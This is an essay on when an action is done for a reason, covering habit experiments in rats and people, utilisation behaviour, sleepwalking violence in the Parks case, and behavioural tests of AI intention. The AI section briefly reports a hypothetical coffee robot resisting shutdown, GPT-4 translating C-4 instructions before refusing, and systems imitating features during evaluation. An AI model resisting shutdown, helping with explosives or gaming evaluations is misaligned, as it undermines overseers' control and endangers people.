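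Before training, the Cardiff researchers had damaged the prelimbic cortex, an area toward the front of the brain, in ten rats, and the infralimbic cortex, just below it, in seven others. When the reward lost its value, the rats with prelimbic damage didn't cut back their pressing on either lever, even the one that had given them only 50 rewards. The rats with infralimbic damage cut back on both, even the one that had given them 500. All the groups had learned to press at similar rates, so the damage hadn't simply made some rats worse at pressing.

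The infralimbic damage might have prevented the rats from forming a habit or from acting on one. In a further experiment, the researchers trained undamaged rats until they had a habit and then temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, which made the rats sensitive to the food's value again. They must still have known what pressing was for, although this knowledge had not been guiding their behaviour. Davidson's distinction fits these rats well, since before the inactivation they had a reason to stop pressing but did not act on it.

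Researchers have found a similar division deeper in the brain, in the striatum. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press a lever for sugar on a schedule that tends to produce habits, and then made the sugar disgusting to them. Some of the rats had damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part. Rats with and without this damage cut their sugar consumption equally, but when they returned to the lever, the undamaged rats kept pressing while the damaged rats pressed less.

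Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, the inner part, pressed as the undamaged rats did. We can learn little about the dorsomedial striatum from this result, because the undamaged rats were already insensitive to the sugar's value. In 2005, Yin and other colleagues used training that left undamaged rats sensitive to value. Damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum made rats insensitive both to the reward's value and to whether pressing still produced the reward.

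The division is less neat than these results suggest. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, argue that the prelimbic cortex matters only for a time, and Sean Ostlund and Bernard Balleine found in 2005 that rats stayed sensitive to the outcome's value when it was damaged after training. The prelimbic cortex may help rats learn what an action produces but not be needed each time they use that knowledge. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, found that rats with damage to the wider medial prefrontal cortex could still adjust to some changes in what pressing did.

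These experiments are still the best evidence that "from habit" and "in order to get food" can be rival explanations of the same movement. An undamaged rat and a rat with dorsolateral damage press the same lever and dislike the same sugar, but only the rat with the damage stops pressing.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

Psychologists have had much more trouble producing such habits in people. In an experiment that Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009, 31 people pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Afterwards, people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

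In five experiments, De Wit and colleagues failed to make behaviour more habitual by training people for longer. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected one of the electrodes. In another, modelled on Tricomi's, people who trained for three days pressed an average of 11,407 times, compared with 2,105 for those who trained for one. Both groups then filled up on one snack and cut back equally on pressing for it. The three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", so their pressing may have become more automatic while still depending on whether they wanted the snack.

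Changing the link between action and outcome hasn't been any better at revealing habits in humans. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) first rewarded students with coins on 60 per cent of the occasions when they pressed a key, and never when they didn't. They then also gave coins on 90 per cent of the occasions when students didn't press, so that students earned more by stopping. In the first of three experiments, students went from pressing in about nine seconds out of ten to fewer than four. They adjusted just as well when they had practised a response four times as much. The other two experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

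Two large attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment also found no effect of longer training, but most people in both groups went on pressing for the devalued snack. The researchers suggested that a single day had been enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who has eaten enough M&M's for now may be happy to earn some for later.

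To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used monetary rewards and devalued one by turning it into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the other 36 changed theirs somewhat. Longer training didn't make people less sensitive to the loss. The 36 tended to rate the devalued reward as more pleasant than the 71 did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed the two earlier studies, they again found that people pressed more persistently if they still liked the snack. But the correlations in the three sets of data were only between 0.20 and 0.32, so liking the reward probably doesn't fully explain why people kept responding.

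Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had more success outside the laboratory. Their participants used a phone app whenever they liked to look for gold worth real money. On the third day for some and the tenth for others, the app told them that their warehouse was full, so they couldn't keep any more gold that day. Opening the app had a small cost, so there was no longer any point in it. The researchers estimate that people with the shorter training opened it about 88 per cent less than on the day before, and people with the longer training 72 to 77 per cent less. This is evidence that repetition made people less sensitive to value, though value still had a large effect after ten days.

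People may form habits in the laboratory but suppress them because they have time to think. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave people six days of training and then made them respond at a fixed moment, sometimes only a fraction of a second after seeing the cue. One group had to learn new responses to some of the cues. With less than half a second to prepare, they were right on 64 per cent of trials with those cues, compared with 89 per cent when the response hadn't changed. The gap narrowed when they had longer. Someone who takes the turning for the office on a Saturday seems to make the same kind of mistake.

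A second group had to stop responding to cues for a reward that had lost its value. Even with the least time, they held back on about 83 per cent of those trials, and more time didn't clearly help. Some had forgotten which cue went with which reward. When the researchers excluded two people who hadn't followed the instructions, those who remembered less made more slips. People who slip because they have forgotten what a response will produce can therefore seem not to care about the outcome.

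Everyday habits may be stronger than those a laboratory can produce in a week. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after about an hour of training, though the researchers had to exclude 30 to 50 per cent of participants and hadn't yet compared the task with real-life habits. So people probably do have habits that are insensitive to the outcome's value, as Carruthers supposes, but practice and ease alone are poor evidence that someone is acting on such a habit.

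### Patients who use whatever is in front of them

In some patients with brain damage, nearby objects seem to prompt actions much as a lever prompts a well-trained rat to press it. In 1983, the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who used whatever he set before them. When he gave them a glass and some water, they poured the water and drank it. One patient who was offered several pairs of spectacles put them on one over another. Lhermitte called this utilisation behaviour. He later took patients into ordinary settings, and one man who was shown a bedroom with the bed turned down undressed and got in.

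Patients said they had used the objects because Lhermitte held them out, and they thought they were supposed to. That would be a good enough reason, since people tend to do what they think their doctor wants. In 1989, Tim Shallice and colleagues tested whether such an expectation could explain the behaviour. They left objects within reach of a patient, L.E., while they talked with him or he worked on unrelated tests. He picked the objects up and used them anyway. Shallice and colleagues called this incidental utilisation, to distinguish it from the kind an examiner induces by presenting an object. They argued that L.E.'s brain had lost some of its ability to suppress familiar routines.

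L.E. can't have been acting on a request from his examiners, but he may have had another reason for using the objects, such as relieving boredom. The patients who drank may have been thirsty. A more informative test would have given them plenty of water first, or filled the jug with something they disliked. The patient who put a second pair of spectacles on over the first provides better evidence, because wearing two pairs at once is no use.

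In anarchic hand, a patient's hand makes purposeful movements against the patient's wishes. The condition usually follows damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes or to the connection between the two halves of the brain. Sergio Della Sala and colleagues described a patient who said that some tea was too hot and that it would be better to wait. The patient's right hand reached for the cup anyway, and the patient had to restrain it with the left hand. This is close to a devaluation test, because the hand reached for the tea even though the patient knew it wasn't worth drinking yet.

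The patient plainly didn't reach for the tea for a reason, but this can be explained by the patient's opposition to the movement as well as by the hand's failure to respond to the heat. Suppose the hand had reached only for drinks at a pleasant temperature, while the patient still protested and tried to hold it back. Its movements would then have varied with the drink's value, but we would still hesitate to say that the patient was reaching. The patients who used Lhermitte's objects didn't protest, which makes it easier to believe that they were acting for reasons of their own.

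### Passing the test

Sensitivity to an outcome's value isn't enough to show that an animal is acting on a belief about what its action will do. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, researchers gave rats a drug to disrupt their memory of lever pressing. The rats still pressed less when the food lost its value, but they adjusted poorly when pressing no longer affected whether they got it. Rats also poke their noses into a food tray because they associate the tray with food, much as the pigeon pecked at its signal, and they do so less often when the food is unattractive. The drugged rats may likewise have approached the lever because they associated it with food.

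An animal that meets both of Heyes and Dickinson's conditions has a much better claim to be acting for a reason. Its behaviour depends on what the action produces and on whether the animal wants that outcome, which is most of what Davidson requires. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, write more cautiously of "belief-like and desire-like" representations. But meeting the conditions doesn't show that the animal deliberated. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* describes goal-directed action as deliberate, but the experiments support that only if "deliberate" just means pursuing a goal.

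Meeting both conditions also doesn't show that the rat recognises its reason as a reason. Butterfill could class its pressing as intelligent but unreflective. Hurley requires less in *Making sense of animals*, arguing that an animal can have its own reasons in particular settings without being able to use the same concepts everywhere, provided that it can make mistakes and its reasons depend on one another. The rats in a devaluation experiment seem to qualify. When no pellets come, a rat that still likes them keeps pressing for a while, apparently because it mistakenly expects food. A rat that had the same training but has come to find pellets disgusting presses less. On any view that doesn't require recognition or speech, I think these rats press, or refrain from pressing, for a reason.

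### Failing it

Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. An animal may not have learned what the outcome is worth to it in its new state, and a person may still want the snack or may have forgotten which key produces it. Even a clear failure rules out only one reason for acting, which is to get the outcome for its current value. A man who visits his aunt every Sunday to keep a promise to his father, and not for enjoyment, may keep going long after he stops enjoying the visits.

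Kalis and Ometto's runner, who reaches for her running shoes the morning after injuring her knee, is harder to classify. Running has lost its value for her, so a psychologist might call this a habit, but she would say she was getting her shoes in order to run. She may have forgotten the injury, in which case she was acting on an outdated view of running's value and could still have had a reason. If she remembered it, had no wish to run and found herself lacing up her shoes anyway, she would be more like the rats that pressed a lever for sugar they disliked, and it would be hard to accept that she was getting her shoes in order to run.

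We could also run a devaluation test on the woman with the glass by giving her plenty to drink before the conversation. If she still sipped as often as usual, she might be doing so because talking dries her mouth, or because sipping gives her a moment to think of what to say next. Before concluding that she drinks for no reason, we would have to check whether she kept sipping when her mouth was comfortable and she didn't need time to think.

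## Whether people acting without awareness respond to reasons

The woman who drank in mid-sentence was awake and could have said what she was doing if asked. Other people carry out complex behaviour while they are asleep or having an epileptic seizure, and may remember nothing about it. Doctors and lawyers call this automatism. If some of these people respond to reasons, people can do so with little or no awareness of what they are doing.

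### The Parks case

Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, got up from the couch where he had fallen asleep, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' home. There he strangled his father-in-law until he lost consciousness, and stabbed his mother-in-law to death with a kitchen knife. He then drove to a police station and told the officers that he had just killed two people.

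The defendant in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992) was under strain. Parks had lost money betting on horses and stolen about $30,000 from his employer, who found out and dismissed him. But he got on well with his parents-in-law, who had supported him throughout and were expecting him for supper that same day to talk about his problems. The prosecution charged him with murder and attempted murder, and he said he had been sleepwalking.

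Five doctors testified in his defence, and the prosecution called no expert to contradict them. They agreed that Parks had been asleep, that sleepwalking is not an illness, and that sleepwalkers cannot think, reflect or act voluntarily. Roger Broughton, a sleep specialist, said that people cannot make a plan while awake and then carry it out in their sleep. In his opinion, Parks could neither have intended what he did nor stopped himself. Several of Parks's relatives had sleep problems too. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, adds that two overnight recordings showed abnormalities in Parks's own sleep.

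Frank Ervin, a neurologist and psychiatrist, explained how someone in this state could drive. During deep sleep, he said, the cortex, which controls thought and voluntary movement, is effectively in a coma, but deeper and older parts of the brain can still control moving about and responding to things, more or less by reflex. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the judge then acquitted him of attempted murder.

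### Automatism in law

In Canada, as in England, a crime normally requires a voluntary act. Someone who pleads automatism therefore denies that they acted voluntarily, not just that they intended to kill. Under Canadian law in 1992, the accused had to point to some evidence of automatism, and the prosecution then had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The Supreme Court had to decide whether Parks's sleepwalking came from a "disease of the mind". If it did, he was entitled only to a verdict of insanity, which could lead to his detention. Courts had used two rough tests. In the first, they considered whether the cause lay within the person or was external, such as a blow to the head. Justice La Forest found this test unhelpful for sleepwalking, because ordinary stress and lack of sleep might affect a sleeping person much as concussion affects someone who is awake. In the second, they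 considered whether the violence was likely to happen again, which the doctors thought almost impossible. All the judges upheld the acquittal, though two wanted the trial judge to consider ordering Parks to take precautions.

The Canadian judges accepted that sleepwalking might, in another case, count as a disease of the mind. An English court had decided in 1991 that it did in the case of a man named Burgess, who hit a friend over the head with a video recorder after they had both fallen asleep. The medical evidence there was different, since a defence doctor had described Burgess's condition as pathological. Spitz and Grant (1993), in *R. v. Parks*, complain that the Canadian judges neither clarified the general test nor settled how to classify sleepwalking. Since the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Stone* (1999), about a man who stabbed his wife 47 times after she insulted him, Canadian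 judges have started by presuming a disease of the mind. This makes an outright acquittal harder for someone like the accused in the Ontario Court of Appeal's *R. v. Luedecke* (2008), who said he had been asleep during a sexual assault.

These classifications depend on medical causes and public safety, so they are weak evidence of whether someone acted for reasons. The legal idea of an involuntary act is also very broad. Lord Denning, whom the Supreme Court of Canada quotes, applied it to both spasms and sleepwalking. Nobody controls a spasm, but Parks opened doors, followed a route and drove past several sets of traffic lights. His acquittal may have been right even if he did some of these things for reasons.

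### What sleepwalkers do and experience

Most sleepwalkers do much less than Parks did. They may sit up, walk about, move furniture or talk, and they can often get round obstacles in a familiar house, though some injure themselves. Their answers may not fit the questions they are asked, and they may fail to recognise people they know well. Parks attacked two people he was fond of, so either he didn't recognise them or recognising them didn't stop him.

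Some sleepwalkers do things that seem to need thought. Caruso describes a woman who had taken the sleeping drug zolpidem. She got out of bed, went into the next room, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day. Afterwards she remembered none of it.

Doctors long assumed that sleepwalkers experience nothing, partly because sleepwalking begins in deep sleep, which they believed to be largely dreamless. Oudiette, Leu and colleagues (2009), in *Dreamlike mentations during sleepwalking and sleep terrors in adults*, interviewed 38 patients with severe sleepwalking or sleep terrors, and 71 per cent remembered at least one dreamlike experience from an episode. Nearly all the experiences were single scenes, usually unpleasant. About a quarter involved aggression, always with the dreamer as the victim. The actions in the dreams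 matched what the patients had done. For example, one sleepwalker who stood up on the bed and raised an arm later remembered trying to hold up a collapsing roof.

The patients in these interviews were recalling episodes that might have happened long before. For *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024) recorded the brain activity of 22 patients as they slept and, to avoid this problem, questioned them as soon as an episode ended. Patients described an experience after 32 of the 57 episodes that led to an interview. They said they had experienced something but couldn't remember what after 14 episodes, and that they had experienced nothing after the other 11. So a sleepwalker who can't describe an experience may still have had one.

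Recordings of brain activity also cast doubt on Ervin's claim that the cortex is in a coma. *Adult NREM Parasomnias* describes recordings from inside a patient's brain during an episode. Areas of the cortex involved in movement showed activity typical of waking, while areas toward the front and sides that combine information showed more of the slow waves of deep sleep. The patient's cortex was apparently only partly asleep.

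It is harder to tell whether sleepwalkers act because of what they dream. They might make up a dream on waking to explain why they are standing on the bed, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made up reasons for choosing stockings. Cataldi and colleagues have some evidence against this. In the 20 seconds before patients moved, activity toward the back of the brain differed depending on whether they later reported an experience. The same team had found a similar difference between dreaming and dreamless sleep. Many patients therefore seem to have been dreaming already when they moved.

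But the dream may not have caused the movement. The reported experience clearly matched the behaviour in only 15 of the 32 cases, and in 13 the two apparently didn't match or were incompatible. Patients who reported no experience usually looked startled or puzzled too, and they talked in nine of those 11 episodes. Cataldi and colleagues suggest that a sudden burst of arousal may come first, and that a brain already in a dreaming state then interprets the arousal as a sign of danger. If so, the arousal could make a patient sit up and also produce the dream that seems to explain the movement.

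This is less plausible for long sequences of behaviour. Episodes in which the experience matched the behaviour lasted 37 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for those without any experience. A burst of arousal might make someone sit up, but it wouldn't explain why they then searched through the sheets. But none of these patients left the bed, and their longest episode lasted less than two minutes, so we can't infer from them that Parks was dreaming as he drove.

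### Epileptic seizures at the piano and the wheel

People with epilepsy sometimes go on with what they were doing during a seizure. Penfield described three such patients in *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975). One was a piano student whose mother would notice a slight break in his practice before he went on playing with some skill. Another had seizures while walking home from work and kept making his way through busy streets. He could tell afterwards that he had had a seizure because he couldn't remember part of the walk. The third would go on driving, and sometimes discovered later that he had gone through red lights.

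Feindel records in *Development of Surgical Therapy of Epilepsy at the Montreal Neurological Institute* that surgeons recognised in the early 1950s how structures on the inner side of the temporal lobe contribute to seizures with automatism. Some of these structures are also important for memory, so a patient's failure to remember a seizure doesn't prove that he was unaware during it. Penfield nevertheless thought that his patients had lost more than memory. They could carry on with an existing purpose or follow a habit, but they could make few decisions for which there was no precedent.

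Unlike Parks, who set off in his sleep, the man walking home had a reason for his journey before the seizure began. That reason may have kept guiding him, or it may only explain how he came to be on that street. Suppose he had planned to stop at a chemist's on the way home that day, which he didn't usually do. If he turned off toward the chemist's during the seizure, his plan was still guiding him. If he walked past it, as we would expect from Penfield's account, he was probably following his usual route out of habit.

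### Levy's argument from routines

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are aware of the facts that make it good or bad. On his account, people are aware of a fact if it is guiding their behaviour and they can easily call it to mind to use in reasoning. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) likewise suggests that lack of awareness, rather than lack of feeling, excuses people. A sleepwalker having a vivid nightmare could therefore still have an excuse, because he is unaware of what is actually happening around him.

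Levy relies on global workspace theory, according to which the brain makes conscious information available to many of its systems at once. When a waking driver sees a child in the road, what she sees can interact with everything she knows and cares about. Caruso explains that, in Levy's view, people who lack this kind of awareness follow "action scripts". These are well-practised chains of movements in which each triggers the next, as when someone changes gear. A person following a script can use what he sees, but only in ways he learned while practising.

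Parks could therefore use what he saw to steer the car and handle the knife. But he wasn't aware that he was stabbing an innocent woman who was begging him to stop, so this information could not conflict with his affection for her or his belief that killing is wrong. Levy concludes that the killing did not express Parks's attitudes. He accepts that some reason might have made Parks behave differently. But Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires a regular pattern of recognising reasons, and Levy thinks nobody following a script shows one.

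The woman who sent emails in her sleep is a difficult case for Levy. She had presumably typed and sent thousands of messages before, but inviting particular friends to dinner the next day is not a fixed chain of movements. Either scripts are more flexible than Levy suggests, or she was more aware than she later remembered. The scientific basis of his argument is also disputed. *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness* (Hatcher 2022) cites Chandra Sripada, who denies that people need wide integration of information to respond flexibly, and Mudrik and colleagues, who deny that only consciousness makes such integration possible.

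Hatcher defends a different requirement, that people can be blameworthy only for responding to a reason they are conscious of. His example is Zac, who steals a bag he believes belongs to a poor widow. Zac's only motive is an unconscious wish to impress his dead father. Hatcher thinks Zac is still to blame, because he takes the bag despite a consideration he is conscious of, namely that its owner is poor. If Hatcher describes the case correctly, Zac is unaware of his motivating reason. So someone could accept that blame requires awareness and still hold that Parks acted for reasons, though he was not to blame.

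### Following the road and making the journey

Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, consider the objection that driving a car requires sensitivity to reasons. A driver has to slow down for bends and keep clear of other cars. If people can do this while asleep, it isn't obvious why they would need consciousness to respond to other kinds of reasons.

They reply that sleepwalkers rely on routines that they learned while conscious. Learning a new skill involves large areas of the cortex, and the active areas shrink with practice. This explains how Parks could drive in his sleep, but it doesn't show that he was not responding to reasons. Railton's experienced driver, who moves over for a cyclist while chatting to her passenger, also relies on routines that she once had to learn. Levy's better reply is that a script is sensitive to only a narrow range of facts. Railton's driver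 would stop if her passenger felt ill, whereas Parks took no notice of his mother-in-law's pleas.

The objection also fails to distinguish a driver's reasons for turning the wheel from his reasons for making the journey. A bend gives someone driving along that road a reason to turn the wheel, but no reason to be driving there. The man who absent-mindedly turns toward his office on a Saturday steers well, and he may brake to avoid the car in front, though he has no reason to go to the office. Similarly, Parks's steering is some evidence that he turned the wheel for a reason, but it provides almost no evidence about whether he had a reason for the journey.

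To find that out, we would need to know whether he would still have gone if the facts about his destination had been different. His parents-in-law were expecting him for supper later that day. Suppose they had told him the evening before that they were going away and had to cancel. If he would then have stayed on the couch, he may have set out to see them, though he was badly mistaken about the time. If he would have driven to their empty house anyway, it is more likely that stress had set off a familiar routine. Similarly, if he could have found another way when roadworks blocked his usual route, his steering was more than a fixed series of movements.

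### A mother looking for her baby

One of Cataldi and colleagues' patients reported having to find a baby daughter who had fallen off the bed. Suppose a mother dreams this and, still asleep, leans over to look under the bed. She wants her daughter to be safe and believes that she is on the floor. If this desire and belief cause her action in the right way, then on Davidson's account she acts for a reason. The baby is asleep in her cot, so the mother's reason, like Othello's, rests on a false belief.

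Anscombe's test would be what the mother would say if someone asked her, while she was looking, why she was leaning out of bed. If she said her baby had fallen, she would know what she was doing and what it was for. Asking her after she woke would be a poorer test, because she might have forgotten. Some of the patients who reported no experience said they weren't aware of having done anything. One man said he had just turned over in bed, when he had sat up with a frightened look. If he knew no more about what he was doing at the time, then on Anscombe's view he did not sit up intentionally.

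On Korsgaard's view, the mother's position is closer to an animal's. She experiences the danger as calling for a search, but she probably can't step back and ask whether she should search, or even whether there is any danger. Schlosser sets a weaker requirement, on which she acted for a reason when she looked if she was disposed to justify looking by saying that her baby had fallen, and this disposition helped to cause her to look.

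Someone who thinks that responding to reasons is enough would need to know what she did next. Her husband could hold up the baby and tell her that their daughter was safe. If she lay down again, she would be responding to the best available reason to stop. If she went on searching, she might still be responding to the facts of her dream, in which the baby was still missing, but nothing outside the dream could correct her motivating reason. This responsiveness is very limited, and Levy is right that it isn't enough for moral responsibility.

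Carruthers could say that fear made her lean over and that she merely dreamed of a reason. This explanation would fit well with Cataldi and colleagues' suggestion that arousal comes first and the sleeper then interprets it as danger. The explanation would fit less well if her actions depended on the details of the dream, so that she looked under the bed when she dreamed that the baby had fallen and ran to the door when she dreamed that someone had carried the baby away.

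The same question arises about Parks's attack. Levy suggests that sleepwalkers may become violent when they take an interruption to a script as a threat. If Parks dreamed that he was under attack and used the knife to defend himself, he had a motivating reason, although nobody was threatening him. If the interruption startled him into violence and he had no such belief, he had no reason at all. He remembered only fragments of that night, and even a clear memory of an attacker might have been his way of making sense of what he had done.

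## How to test from behaviour whether an AI system acts for a reason

To find out whether Parks set out to see his parents-in-law, we would need to know whether he would have driven to an empty house, and we can't rerun that night to check. With an AI system, researchers can run this kind of test as often as they like, changing one fact each time. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a formal test of intention on such comparisons and applies it to game-playing programs and a language model.

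### Guaranteeing the outcome

The test is about the intention with which an agent acts, as when Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them. Ward and colleagues generalise this in their first definition, which says that an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once the same outcome was guaranteed under it. The agent doesn't need to have planned anything beforehand.

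In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose that the payout is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −3, and his regret about the car is worth −1. Lighting the fire is then worth 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 to him, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. To test an outcome, we suppose that Bob lights no fire and the outcome happens anyway.

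| What happens although Bob lights no fire | What lighting no fire is then worth | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays him | 10 | Yes, because 10 is at least 6 |
| Alice's car burns | −1 | No, because −1 is less than 6 |
| Lightning burns the garage, with all the same results | 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 | Yes, because 6 is at least 6 |

Bob foresaw the payout and the loss of the car equally clearly, but of the two he intended only the payout. He also intended the garage to burn, because that was how he would get the money, though he was sorry to lose it.

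The definition therefore covers means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It gets beans, works the espresso machine and resists being switched off before it has finished. If the machine already had beans in it, the robot could skip that step, so it intended to get the beans. By the same reasoning, it intended to stay switched on, even if nobody gave it that goal.

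### Several reasons, and luck

The first definition can fail when an agent has several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she wouldn't give for any one of these alone. Suppose each benefit is worth 5 to her and the donation costs 7, so donating is worth 15 − 7 = 8. If she would get one benefit anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 5. She would still donate, so no single benefit passes the test. If she would get any two anyway, keeping her money would be worth 10, so she wouldn't donate and the two together pass.

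Ward and colleagues' second definition allows for this. An outcome is intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that pass together, and no smaller part of the set would pass. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a pair. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. Adding the newsletter never helps a set to pass, so she didn't intend to get the newsletter.

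This helps with the grocer who keeps his prices fair out of concern for both his customers and his reputation, when either motive would be enough. Suppose a fund refunded every customer he overcharged, and nothing could harm his reputation. If he raised his prices only when both guarantees were in place, he had been keeping them fair for both reasons.

A more principled grocer might keep charging fair prices even then, because he thinks cheating is wrong whoever pays for it. The test would miss his reason, since nobody can guarantee that he doesn't cheat while he cheats. It would also miss the reason of the man who visits his aunt to keep a promise. The test detects only what an agent is trying to bring about, but people also act because of promises, debts and insults, so an agent that fails it may still have acted for a reason.

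The third definition deals with luck. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it heads for the mines, the spy gets what he wanted but didn't intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever he had signalled. Ward and colleagues therefore ask what the agent intended in particular circumstances. They compare the expected utility of the agent's actual policy (its rule for choosing in each circumstance) with that of an alternative policy. For the alternative, they fix the outcomes in question at the values the actual policy would have produced, but only in the circumstances where the agent intended them. The alternative must then be at least as good as the actual policy, and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances may achieve this.

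### Judging by behaviour alone

These definitions depend on what the agent values and believes. Ward and colleagues illustrate the role of belief with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't believe that hitting the pedestrian would kill his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle that way.

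Researchers seldom know what an AI system values or believes, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the test, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. This is close to Heyes and Dickinson's condition that a rat should press a lever less once food comes just as often without pressing.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version gives the same answers as the original if the agent always adapts optimally. It must choose the best policy after every change to its environment and depart from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. Otherwise the behavioural test can give the wrong answer. Suppose rescuers had been about to take the weight off Davidson's climber. The thought of letting go would never have occurred to him, so it wouldn't have unnerved him, and he would have held on. His behaviour changes when we guarantee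 the outcome, so by the behavioural test he let go to be rid of the weight. In fact his hold loosened because he was frightened, not because letting go was his best option.

A thermostat also passes the test, since it leaves the heating off if the sun is certain to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition applies to a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as maximising utility. An agent can also fail the test by adapting badly. If it doesn't notice that it already has what it wanted, it will carry on as before.

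Their first real case is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin right in front of the character instead, the program ignored it and ran to the end as usual. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for running there, although it would have seemed to be one during training. A second program, trained with coins in many places, collected the coin wherever it was instead of running to the end.

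Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

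In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then "banana".

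The comparison with the apple makes this the better demonstration, because it rules out the possibility that GPT-4 stops hinting whenever someone names a fruit. The ambulance example has no such comparison. Small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer, so the researchers could have added an irrelevant sentence, such as "It is raining", to see whether the advice changed anyway. They also report only single exchanges, which can't show how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way.

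Their last example shows how the test can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or perhaps naming C-4 made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. A fairer comparison would have named C-4 both times and changed only whether the user already knew how to make it.

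### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of five features: purpose, foresight, acting unprompted, commitment over time and coherence. The average determines how closely people should supervise the system. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts would score about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest of five levels. They haven't yet tried the method on real systems and warn that a system might imitate these features during evaluation.

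The method may help people decide how much supervision a system needs, but an average score is a poor guide to whether the system acts for reasons. A system that scored 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and reach the same level as the contract assistant, even though it is hard to see what such a system would be acting for.

Fleig-Goldstein (2025), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a sign that a system is committed to a norm: when its internal limits change, it changes how it thinks so that it keeps performing as well as its resources allow. Suppose that an assistant always checks its quotations, and an engineer reduces its memory so that it can no longer hold a whole book. If it starts keeping notes so that it can go on checking, it seems committed to accuracy, but if it starts guessing, its commitment was weaker.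 This sort of test might detect the principled grocer's reason, which Ward and colleagues' test misses.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

The philosopher Seth Lazar studies normative competence, his term for the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he distinguishes an analytical part, knowing which reasons support which actions, from a practical part, being disposed to act accordingly. People can have one without the other. For example, on Arpaly's reading, Huck Finn responds well to Jim's humanity even though he is very bad at explaining why he should.

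Lazar's group has mostly tested the analytical part. In a study from April 2025, people and language models analysed 12 written moral cases. Judges who didn't know who or what had written each analysis rated the models' at least as highly as the people's, but the models did relatively worse when the researchers added irrelevant detail. In a later study of 1,000 cases, distractions badly confused one very small model but otherwise hardly affected which morally relevant facts the models picked out. Lazar admits that the test may not be hard enough to separate the better models.

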